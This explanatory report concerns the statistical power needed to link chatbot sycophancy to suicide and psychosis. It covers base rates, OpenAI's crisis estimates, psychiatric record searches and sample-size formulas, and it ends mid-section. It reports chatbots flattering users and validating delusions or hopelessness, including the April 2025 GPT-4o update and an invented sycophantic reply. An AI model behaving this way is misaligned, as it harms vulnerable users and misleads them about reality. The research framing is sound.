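# Statistical power for linking chatbot traits to suicide and psychosis

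## Chatbot sycophancy, rare psychiatric outcomes and statistical power

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or the user's own interests support. Since 2025, psychiatrists and AI companies have worried that it may contribute to suicide and to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. They base this concern mostly on individual cases. Testing it requires comparing how often these outcomes occur among users of more and less sycophantic chatbots. The outcomes are so rare that a study of ordinary size would probably miss a real effect. A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists.

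In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that two colleagues keep glancing at each other in meetings and that he now knows they are monitoring him. A sycophantic chatbot replies that he is unusually perceptive and should trust his instincts, then offers to help him log further signals. A less sycophantic chatbot replies that this sounds frightening, mentions that colleagues exchange glances for many ordinary reasons, and asks how he has been sleeping. Both replies are kind, but the sycophantic one treats his belief as established.

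Most research on sycophancy has used questions with a right answer, such as mathematics, where a sycophantic chatbot agrees with a user's mistake. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* that relationship problems and emotional crises have no such answer. They had 877 people in three samples rate chatbot conversations, and the ratings fell into three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. The components correlated only weakly to moderately, so a chatbot can be effusive without endorsing anything false. In the example above, uncritical agreement seems the most likely cause, and a study that treats sycophancy as one quantity could fail to separate it from harmless enthusiasm.

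### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The question became urgent because of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the new version praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

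The sycophancy came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's responses against several reward signals and adjusts the model towards responses that score well. The April update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

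Before launch, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The user test relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a flattering model can do well on all of these measures. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' response and later called that decision wrong.

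OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. One firm had therefore changed a personality trait of a product with an audience larger than most countries, for a few days, and then changed it back. In its second account OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as safety concerns. Neither account estimates how many people came to harm, if any did. (Whether researchers could use the episode as a natural experiment is a matter of study design.)

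### A proposed chain from agreement to crisis

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe how harm might develop. A person starts by using the chatbot for work or study and comes to trust it. The conversation turns to personal or philosophical matters, and the person discloses an unusual idea that they might have kept from a friend. The chatbot validates it, sometimes adding fabricated details that seem to confirm it. The person becomes more convinced and spends longer on the same theme, often alone and short of sleep, while friends and relatives who might have objected are no longer involved. In severe cases this ends in an acute crisis, which may include self-harm or a risk of suicide.

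The chain for despair would work the same way. A user writes that nothing will ever improve, the chatbot agrees that the situation sounds hopeless, and the user grows more hopeless while seeing fewer people and sleeping less. This version is less developed because Olisaeloka and colleagues built theirs around delusions. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions, but also towards a suicidal crisis. They stress that a person can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal even if no single chatbot message looks dangerous. They cite publicly reported cases, including that of a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

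All of this is a hypothesis, and Olisaeloka and colleagues call their mechanism provisional. Individual cases cannot confirm it. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness who came to believe, during long chatbot sessions, that she could communicate with her dead brother. In the chat logs, the chatbot encourages the belief. But she was also sleep-deprived and taking a prescription stimulant, and nobody can know what would have happened with a blunter chatbot. Cases would also occur regularly by coincidence. Among 500 million chatbot users with roughly the US suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, about 190 would die by suicide on an average day even if chatbots had no effect, and some would leave long chat histories.

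Another possible explanation is reverse causation, in which people who are already becoming ill turn to chatbots more. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this plausible. They also consider it plausible that early symptoms drive heavy use, which then worsens the symptoms. Reverse causation is hard to dismiss because the intermediate steps in the proposed causal pathway are also early signs of illness. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, lists social withdrawal and disrupted sleep among the changes that often come before psychosis. It adds that people commonly have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before they receive treatment, so someone diagnosed after they started using a chatbot may already have been ill when they started.

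Reverse causation is most obviously a problem in studies that compare heavy users with light ones. Comparing chatbots that differ in sycophancy looks safer, because a user's illness does not change a company's software, but it does not remove the problem entirely. Chatbots pick up the user's framing, and OpenAI reports that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations makes sycophancy worse. A person who repeatedly tells a chatbot about a fixed belief may therefore get more agreement from it than other users of the same model do, in which case the illness has partly caused the exposure to sycophancy.

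### Suicide, psychosis and two ways of counting them

Researchers must define the outcomes they count. NIMH's *Suicide* defines suicide as death from self-directed injurious behaviour with intent to die. It defines a suicide attempt as self-directed, potentially injurious behaviour with the same intent, whether or not injury results, and suicidal ideation as thinking about, considering or planning suicide. CDC's *Definitions* restricts attempts to acts that the person survives. Without that restriction, a study that adds attempts and suicides together could count the same death twice.

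Psychosis is a collection of symptoms rather than a single disease. People with psychosis typically have delusions (false beliefs, such as the conviction that television presenters are sending them messages) and hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that others do not). It can occur with or without schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression. NAMI (the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity) explains that first-episode psychosis is the time when a person first shows signs of losing contact with reality. The name does not imply that more episodes will follow. The popular term "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that the reported cases feature delusions far more often than hallucinations, so a study that counts only clinically diagnosed episodes may miss some of them.

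Here, a severe outcome means a suicide, a medically serious suicide attempt or a clinically diagnosed psychotic episode. Researchers can count cases by prevalence or by incidence. Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition, or show a sign of it, at a given time or within a given period. NIMH's figure that 5.5% of US adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024 is a prevalence, and it includes people whose thoughts began long before they first used a chatbot. Incidence is the number of new cases per unit of person-time, usually person-years. One person-year is one person observed for one year, or four people observed for three months each. The 2023 US suicide rate of 14.1 per 100,000 is an incidence, as is NIMH's estimate that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year.

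Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* describes incidence as useful for studying causes and prevalence as useful mainly for planning resources. A study's conclusion can depend on which measure it uses. If sycophantic chatbots prolonged psychotic episodes but never caused one, prevalence among their users would rise and incidence would not change.

### What a study can detect

Suppose 100,000 people use a sycophantic chatbot for a year and another 100,000, alike in every other respect, use a less sycophantic one. Suppose also that the suicide rate in the second group is 14 per 100,000 person-years and that sycophancy doubles it. The expected counts are then 28 suicides in the first group and 14 in the second. CTSpedia's *Measure of Association* defines the rate ratio as one incidence rate divided by the other, so here it is 2. A rate ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

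Actual counts vary by chance around expected ones, so the researchers need a rule for telling an effect from luck. If sycophancy made no difference, each of the 42 suicides would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a fair coin toss. A split of 28 to 14 or more lopsided, in either direction, would then occur about 4.4% of the time, and a split of 27 to 15 or more lopsided about 9% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, so here they need a split of at least 28 to 14. The convention limits false positives, which are findings of an effect where none exists.

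The significance threshold does not limit false negatives, which are failures to detect a real effect. If the sycophantic chatbot doubles the suicide rate, each suicide has a two-in-three chance of falling in the sycophantic group. At least 28 of the 42 suicides would then fall in that group in only 57% of such studies, so the power is 57%. The other 43% would fail to detect the doubling, and a careless reader could take any of them as reassurance. Fayers and Machin (1995), in *Sample size*, a guide to planning medical trials, regard 80% as a realistic lower limit for power in most settings. They also warn that a non-significant result from a weak study leaves the question unresolved.

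With half as many people, 50,000 per group, the expected total would fall to 21 suicides. The researchers would then need a split of 16 to 5, and power would drop to 25%. Doubling the original study would raise the expected total to 84 suicides and power to about 85%.

The number of users affects power only through the number of suicides expected among them. Following 400,000 people per group for three months would give the same 42 expected suicides and the same power, as would following 10,000 people per group for a year if their underlying suicide rate were ten times higher. A two-week product test on 100,000 users would have about 0.5 expected suicides.

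Fayers and Machin use two extreme trials to show that information about survival comes from observed deaths. A trial that has enrolled every patient but recorded no deaths contains no information about survival, while one in which every patient has died contains complete information. In their worked example, a trial of stomach cancer surgery needed 270 deaths to reach 90% power, and 400 patients were enough because the disease kills most patients within five years. At a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 people per year, observing 270 suicides would take about 1.9 million person-years.

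A shortage of events also limits how well researchers can account for rival explanations. In *Survival Analysis Part III*, Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003) explain that power depends on the number of events rather than participants, and cite simulations suggesting at least 10 events for each variable in the statistical model. Forty-two suicides would therefore support about four variables. One would be sycophancy, leaving three to cover age, sex, earlier psychiatric illness, loneliness, drug use and anything else that might differ between the two groups.

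Researchers need to know how many users a study must observe, and for how long, to have a fair chance of detecting a plausible effect on suicide or psychosis. They also need to know whether they can count something more common instead, such as suicidal thoughts or growing delusional conviction. This would help only if a chatbot's effect on the common outcome reliably predicts its effect on the rare one.

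## How often suicide, suicide attempts and psychosis occur among chatbot users

To calculate how many users a study needs, researchers need a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a population without the exposure under study. Nobody appears to have published a suicide or psychosis rate for chatbot users, so researchers have to start from rates in the general population and estimate how much chatbot users might differ. OpenAI and two health systems have published figures on chatbot users in crisis, but none of them measures how often new cases occur over time.

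### Rates in the general population

Suicide figures are the most reliable of the three because they come from death records. Garnett and Zehner (2025) report a US rate of 14.1 per 100,000 for 2023, with 22.7 for males and 5.9 for females, in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*. They adjusted these rates for age by weighting each age group according to a standard population, so that an ageing population does not by itself change the rate. The national rate has changed little since 2018, but in 2023 state rates ranged from 7.2 in New Jersey to 28.2 in Alaska. *Suicide Deaths*, an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, gives a national rate of 13.7 for 2024. The world rate is lower, at 8.9 per 100,000 for 2021, according to a World Health Organization estimate cited in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts*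 (2025).

Figures for suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts depend on what people are willing to report. The US government's mental health and substance abuse agency surveyed more than 60,000 people in 2025 (SAMHSA, 2026). Among adults, 5.3% reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year and 0.9% reported an attempt. Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, 10.3% reported serious thoughts and 2.9% reported an attempt. An attempt is an event, so the adult figure of 0.9% is close to an annual incidence of 900 people per 100,000. The 5.3% is a prevalence because it can include people whose suicidal thoughts began years earlier.

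The 0.9% covers everyone who said they had tried to kill themselves, whatever the injury, so the rate of medically serious attempts must be lower. Other features of the survey could make its figures too low. According to SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026), the survey leaves out people in jails and mental health institutions, homeless people outside shelters, and active-duty military personnel. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) shows that 1.8% of adolescents were unsure whether they had attempted suicide and 5.0% declined to answer, together more than twice the 2.9% who said yes.

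Suicide attempts are far more common than suicide deaths. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* lists 48,824 US suicides in 2024 and an estimated 2.2 million adults who attempted suicide, or about 45 for every death. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests a worldwide ratio of more than 20 attempts per death.

The best summary for psychosis is *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019), which pooled studies that counted first episodes in people aged 18 to 64. It estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7), and the rate for men was 1.44 times the rate for women. That interval describes only the average, and rates varied widely between studies. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, which compared districts using the same approach, reports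 a tenfold range, from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 61.4 in southeast London. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* gives a similar rate of 63.1 for south London.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers find cases. Jongsma and colleagues report that rates of non-affective psychosis (psychosis that is not part of a mood disorder) were almost ten times as high in registers covering an entire health system as in studies that counted people arriving at a relevant service. Records of the same type can also differ. In *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis*, the rate among men aged about 21 to 40 was 96.1 per 100,000 person-years in one set of primary-care records and 50.7 in another. A team should therefore take its base rate from the same records it plans to use to identify participants' outcomes.

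| Outcome | Population | Frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, per 100,000 a year | US, 2024 | 13.7 | KFF |
| | US, 2023: everyone / male / female | 14.1 / 22.7 / 5.9 | Garnett and Zehner |
| | US males, 2023: 15–24 / 25–44 / 45–64 / 75 and over | 21.2 / 29.8 / 29.2 / 40.7 | Garnett and Zehner |
| | US females, 2023: same age groups | 5.5 / 7.7 / 8.6 / 5.1 | Garnett and Zehner |
| | World, 2021 | 8.9 | IASP |
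| Suicide attempt in the past 12 months | US, 2025: adults / ages 12–17 | 0.9% / 2.9% | SAMHSA |
| Serious suicidal thoughts in the past 12 months | US, 2025: adults / ages 12–17 | 5.3% / 10.3% | SAMHSA |
| First-episode psychosis, per 100,000 person-years | Several countries, ages 18–64 | 26.6 | Jongsma and colleagues |
| | Ages 18–24: men / women | 61.0 / 27.0 | *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* |

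### How chatbot users may differ

*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey in which 52% of Americans used chatbots weekly. Recent national rates therefore cover many chatbot users, and if chatbots raise the risk of suicide, those rates already include some of the increase.

A chatbot's users can still differ from the population in age. Among US males, the suicide rate at 75 and over is nearly twice the rate at 15 to 24, while first episodes of psychosis are most common between 18 and 24. Mostly young users would probably have fewer suicides and more first episodes of psychosis than national rates predict.

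Sex matters even more for suicide. Suppose all the users of two chatbots are aged 25 to 44, and that men make up 70% of users of the first and 50% of users of the second. The rates in the table give an expected suicide rate of 23.2 per 100,000 among users of the first chatbot and 18.8 among users of the second. The first rate would be 24% higher even if neither chatbot affected anyone. Researchers who did not account for sex could mistake this difference for an effect of sycophancy.

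People also choose chatbots because of how they feel. Mills Rodrigo cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had consulted generative AI for mental health advice, including 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports shares of roughly 25% to 50% in surveys from Germany, the UK and the US, and notes that there are few estimates for psychiatric patients. Companion chatbots may attract different users. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, describe a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 90% of whom were lonely. An assistant bought by a company for its programmers would presumably have fewer lonely users.

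Other differences could lower the rates. People in hospital, in prison or without a home may use chatbots less than others, and some of them are at high risk. Without data on a chatbot's users, researchers cannot tell whether the users' suicide rate is above or below the national rate.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI has published the only large-scale figures on possible crises among users of a general chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The shares of messages are 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicide, but the suicide figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal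 thoughts.

Storyboard18's *Over a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly, says OpenAI* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the two shares correspond to at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI's categories overlap, so some people may be in both groups. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

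No newer prevalence estimate seems to have appeared by October 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports later OpenAI results on the quality of responses, such as the share that followed safety policies in simulated conversations about self-harm. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* describes OpenAI's first report on teenagers as covering time spent and breaks taken. Neither article mentions a new count of users in crisis.

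Converting a weekly share into an annual rate requires knowing how often the same users recur, which OpenAI has not published. For psychosis or mania, the annual share lies somewhere between 0.07% of users, if OpenAI detected the same people every week, and 52 times that, or 3.6%, if it detected entirely different people each week.

Even a count of different people over a year would not be an incidence, because many of them would have become ill before the year began. When a condition is rare and its frequency is steady, prevalence ($P$) is approximately incidence ($I$) multiplied by average duration ($D$):

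$$P \approx I \times D$$

A weekly prevalence of 0.07%, or 70 per 100,000, is compatible with very different incidences. If the signs lasted one week in each case, the incidence would have to be 3,640 per 100,000 person-years, about 137 times the rate that Jongsma and colleagues found. If they lasted 2.6 years on average, an ordinary incidence of 27 per 100,000 person-years would be enough.

The figure for suicidal planning has the same problem. SAMHSA found that 1.8% of US adults made a suicide plan in 2025. If ChatGPT users made plans at the same rate, and everyone who made one discussed it with ChatGPT every week for one month of the year, about 0.15% of users would discuss a plan in any given week. OpenAI's estimate could therefore arise even if the chatbot had no effect. It would also be consistent with an increase in planning among users if most people who plan suicide never tell ChatGPT.

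A person whose chat shows signs of psychosis may not have a psychotic illness. OpenAI's category covers possible signs of psychosis or mania, and mania can occur without psychosis. Some users are writing fiction or asking on behalf of a relative. Other users are psychotic but never mention it to the chatbot.

### Why many flagged users may not be ill

To find rare conversations among hundreds of millions of users, a company needs a classifier, a program that flags conversations of a given type. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it doesn't flag. When true cases are very rare, even a classifier with excellent specificity raises many false alarms.

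Take a million users, of whom 0.07%, or 700, have real signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier with 80% sensitivity flags 560 of them. The other 999,300 users have no such signs, but with 99.9% specificity the classifier still flags one in a thousand of them, or about 999. It therefore flags 1,559 users in total, or 0.16% of the million, and only 36% of them correctly. Epidemiologists call the correct share the positive predictive value, and computer scientists call it precision. With the same prevalence and sensitivity, it depends heavily on small changes in specificity:

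| Specificity | Users flagged | Flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.06% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.16% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 0.07% | 85% |

The true prevalence can also be estimated from the share of users flagged, but the result depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. Suppose that 0.07% is the share of users a classifier flagged, with no correction for errors, and that its sensitivity is 80%. At a specificity of 99.99%, the true prevalence would be about 0.075%. At 99.95%, it would be about 0.025%. At 99.93%, false alarms would account for every flag. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, which compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But it did not publish its system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for false alarms.

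False alarms also make differences between chatbots look smaller. Suppose that a sycophantic chatbot doubles the true prevalence from 0.07% to 0.14%. With the 99.9% specificity above, the flagged share rises from 0.156% to 0.212%, an increase of only 36%. Errors can also create false differences. If users of the sycophantic chatbot write more, the classifier may raise more false alarms because it has more text to process, even if the users are no more ill. Researchers who use flags as an outcome would need clinicians to check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations for each chatbot.

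### Two searches of psychiatric records

Health records avoid some of these problems because a clinician has examined the patient. Researchers in Tennessee and Denmark have searched such records for mentions of chatbots.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 behavioural health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville for AI-related keywords. The notes were written between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The study kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and two raters then read the notes and discarded incidental matches, which left 73 patients. The raters judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them, or 0.013% of all patients searched. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use, and the remaining 17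 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

Seventeen of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis" were in their first psychotic episode, but the raters judged that the chatbot had precipitated new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18 cases, they judged that it had amplified existing symptoms. Worsening an existing episode does not raise incidence. The raters worked from clinicians' notes rather than chat logs, and used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

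The Danish study, which Aarhus University's *New research* summarises, covered nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. A group led by the psychiatry professor Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the patients' notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two assessors independently looked for signs that chatbot use might have contributed to symptoms, and settled disagreements by discussion. They identified 38 patients whom chatbot use appeared to have harmed. Eleven of these had delusions, the largest category, and six had suicidality or self-harm, the next largest. The assessors also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

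Both searches probably missed many cases. A case appears only if the patient reaches a clinic, the patient and clinician discuss chatbots, the clinician writes this down and the note contains a word the researchers searched for. Neither team could assume that clinicians routinely asked about chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, adds that some patients disclose their chatbot use but not what they told the chatbot. Many people at risk never reach a clinic. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) reports that only 50.3% of US adults with such thoughts had received any mental health treatment in the past year. The figure was only 42.6% among men, who account for most suicides.

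Østergaard calls the Danish cases the tip of the iceberg. He may be right, but nobody has measured how many cases go unrecorded. If Vanderbilt's clinicians recorded one case in ten, the true number would be 280, and if they recorded half, it would be 56. Clinicians could also overcount, since one who has read about AI psychosis may blame a chatbot for an episode that would have happened anyway.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, but the figures cannot support each other because they are shares of different things. The 0.013% is a share of Vanderbilt patients in behavioural health care over more than three years, including patients who never used a chatbot. OpenAI's figures are shares of the ChatGPT users active in a single week and of the messages they send. The closest match, between 0.013% and 0.01%,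 therefore compares a share of patients with a share of messages. Bergson and colleagues also counted only patients with a psychotic diagnosis whose illness a chatbot seemed to have worsened, whereas OpenAI estimated how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause.

In the Danish study, 38 of about 54,000 patients is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania. The match means little, because the 38 include people with eating disorders, anxiety and obsessions. The share with delusions is 0.02%. None of these percentages estimates how often chatbot users become psychotic. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many of the patients used chatbots and when each became ill.

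### The cluster of cases after GPT-4o

Vanderbilt's clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. A preprint of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, described these patients as presenting after the release of "the more sycophantic GPT-4o". In the published version, Bergson and colleagues say the timing coincides with documented sycophancy in the model, but that their design cannot establish causation.

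The search covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it. There were four cases in the first period, about one every four months, and 24 in the second, about one a month, so the monthly number was roughly four and a half times as high after the release. If the average number of patients using chatbots each month grew by the same factor, the number of cases per user did not change.

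Growth on that scale is plausible. ChatGPT became public on 30 November 2022, the day before the search period began, so almost no patients could have been using it at the start. It had 500 million weekly users worldwide by April 2025 and more than 800 million by October 2025. Bergson and colleagues did not measure use among Vanderbilt's patients, so nobody can calculate whether the risk per user rose.

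Clinicians may also have become more likely to record chatbot use. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in the Danish notes to greater awareness among staff, and American clinicians were reading the same news. A case after May 2024 also does not necessarily involve GPT-4o. The notes identified ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and by October 2025 its default model was GPT-5. A proper comparison would require knowing how many patients used each model each month and how many became ill while using it. Researchers could get these figures by matching chatbot accounts to health records (record linkage).

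### Planning values and their uncertainty

For suicide, 14 per 100,000 person-years is a reasonable planning value for a general-purpose chatbot with US users, but it could easily be wrong for a particular product. In the earlier example of 100,000 users per group and a doubled risk, a base rate of 14 gave 42 expected suicides. The world rate of about 9 would give 27, and the US male rate of about 23 would give 69.

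The corresponding rate for a first psychotic episode is 27 per 100,000 person-years, so we would expect 81 episodes in the same study. This rate is less certain than the one for suicide. NIMH's range of 15 to 100 implies 45 to 300 expected episodes, and which records are used could change the number as much as which users are studied.

Intermediate outcomes are much more common. Among US adults, 5.3% have serious suicidal thoughts in a year and 0.9% attempt suicide. The second figure includes people whose attempts caused little or no injury, so a team that wants to count only medically serious attempts cannot plan with it. The team would first have to measure how often medically serious attempts appear in the hospital records it intends to use.

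## Calculating the number of users and the length of follow-up

In the earlier example, 200,000 users followed for a year gave only a 57% chance of detecting a doubled suicide rate. To plan a better study, researchers first choose the smallest effect they want to detect. They then calculate how many events (suicides, attempts or first psychotic episodes) they must observe, how many person-years would produce them, and how many users to follow and for how many months.

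### The smallest effect worth detecting

*Statistical significance and sample size calculations*, a chapter of a biostatistics textbook, defines the minimal clinically relevant difference as the smallest difference that clinicians and patients would care about. In one example, a trial of a food programme for people with diabetes, this difference was half a percentage point of haemoglobin A1c, a measure of blood sugar. Nobody appears to have set such a threshold for chatbots and suicide. A threshold based on what matters to an individual patient would be too high for a product with a huge number of users.

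Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and their suicide rate is 9 per 100,000 a year, about the world average. Around 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If sycophancy raised the rate by 5% (a rate ratio of 1.05), there would be another 5,400 deaths a year. Each user's extra risk would be about one in 220,000 a year.

A large effect on the average user is also unlikely. If a fifth of Americans had used chatbots that doubled their risk of suicide, the national rate would have risen from 14 to about 17 per 100,000, but it has changed little since 2018. Other trends could have hidden a rise, but researchers who design a study to detect only a doubling will probably miss whatever effect there is.

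A small average effect can reflect a large effect on a few people. If sycophancy doubled the risk only in a vulnerable group that accounts for 10% of suicides, the ratio across all users would be 1.1. *Treating non-responders*, a simulation study of cancer trials, shows how much this dilution can increase the required sample. In one scenario, a drug cut the event rate by 60% in patients who responded to it, after an initial lag. The required sample rose from 82 to 541 when the share of responders fell from 60% to 20%. Enrichment, or recruiting people at higher risk, can reduce the dilution.

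### From the effect to the number of events

The usual formula for the number of events comes from the statistician David Schoenfeld, who published it in 1983:

$$D = \frac{(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{p(1-p)(\ln RR)^2}$$

Here $D$ is the total number of events in both groups, $RR$ is the rate ratio and $p$ is the exposed share of users. When the groups are the same size, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, its largest possible value. The two $z$ values are distances from the centre of the normal curve, in standard errors. The first is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, because 5% of the area under the curve lies farther than that from the centre. The second is 0.84 for 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

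Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives the formula for equal groups. The derivation uses the natural logarithm of the rate ratio, which places a doubling and a halving equally far from zero, which means no effect. The standard error of the estimate, a measure of its typical chance error, is about $2/\sqrt{D}$. The estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true value were exactly that far from zero, the estimate would fall short half the time, so 80% power requires the true value to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 standard errors in total. Setting $\ln RR = 2.80 \times 2/\sqrt{D}$ and solving for $D$ gives the formula.

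For a ratio of 1.5, the logarithm is 0.405 and its square is 0.164, so the study needs 191 events. It needs 945 for a ratio of 1.2 and 3,457 for a ratio of 1.1. Halving the logarithm of the ratio quadruples the number of events needed. The formula does not include the base rate, so the same counts apply to suicide, attempts and psychosis.

For a serious side effect, 80% power may be too low. *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, a commentary by Beasley and Tamura on side effects of psychiatric drugs, describes higher power as desirable in that case. Raising power to 90% increases the number of events needed to detect a ratio of 1.5 from 191 to 256. Also using a 1% significance level increases it to 363.

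*Statistical significance and sample size calculations* stresses that the effect researchers plan for is larger than the smallest result that would be significant. With 191 events, an observed ratio of about 1.33 is significant. But if the true ratio were 1.33, a study of this size would miss it half the time. If the true ratio were 1.2, the power would be only 24%.

A significant result may also leave open whether the effect is large enough to matter. *A sample size planning approach* therefore suggests making a study large enough that its confidence interval would probably exclude effects much smaller than the one of interest, for example those less than half as large. Half of a 1.5 ratio is 1.22 on the logarithmic scale. A study needs 764 events, four times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of excluding ratios up to 1.22.

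### From events to person-years

To convert events into person-years, researchers divide the number of events by the average event rate across both groups. If the suicide rate is twice as high in the exposed group, at 28 per 100,000 person-years compared with 14 in the unexposed group, the average is 21. Dividing 66 events by 0.00021 gives about 314,000 person-years. The table uses the base rates from the previous section and gives the total person-years for two groups of equal size.

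| | Ratio 2 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events needed | 66 | 191 | 945 | 3,457 | 13,189 |
| Person-years: suicide (14 per 100,000) | 314,000 | 1.09 million | 6.1 million | 23.5 million | 92 million |
| Person-years: first-episode psychosis (27 per 100,000) | 163,000 | 566,000 | 3.2 million | 12.2 million | 48 million |
| Person-years: any suicide attempt (900 per 100,000) | 4,900 | 17,000 | 95,000 | 366,000 | 1.4 million |

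The last row covers attempts of any severity. If only one attempt in ten were medically serious, a study of serious attempts would need ten times as many person-years.

Schoenfeld's formula roughly agrees with a calculation by Beasley and Tamura, who used a different statistical test. They considered a side effect that occurs in 0.6% of patients on a drug and 0.5% of other patients, a ratio of 1.2, and found that a trial would need 87,851 patients per group. Schoenfeld's formula gives 945 events, which at an average risk of 0.55% means about 85,900 patients per group. Beasley and Tamura call even 7,905 patients per group "a practical impossibility" for trials of psychiatric drugs.

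A 5% rise in the suicide rate among 1.2 billion users would cause 5,400 deaths a year, yet it would be nearly undetectable. Detecting it would require data on about 13,200 suicides. At the world rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, that means 143 million person-years of follow-up, or 12% of those users followed for a year. Even then, a small difference in the share of men using each chatbot, such as 54% against 50%, could produce or hide an effect of this size.

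### Unequal and dissimilar groups

Schoenfeld's formula is an approximation that works best for small effects. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that the formula calculates chance variation as if there were no effect. With equal groups, it therefore underestimates the number of events needed, and the error grows with the effect. When outcomes are rare, the paper's formula reduces to Schoenfeld's, except that $p$ is the exposed group's expected share of events instead of its share of users.

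If sycophancy doubles the suicide rate and the groups are equal in size, two-thirds of the suicides should occur in the exposed group. Correcting for this raises the requirement from 66 suicides to 74, or about 352,000 person-years. For a rate ratio of 1.5, the requirement rises from 191 to 199, and for 1.2 it rises by less than 1%.

The correction matters more when one group is much larger than the other. The following figures are for suicide and a ratio of 1.5.

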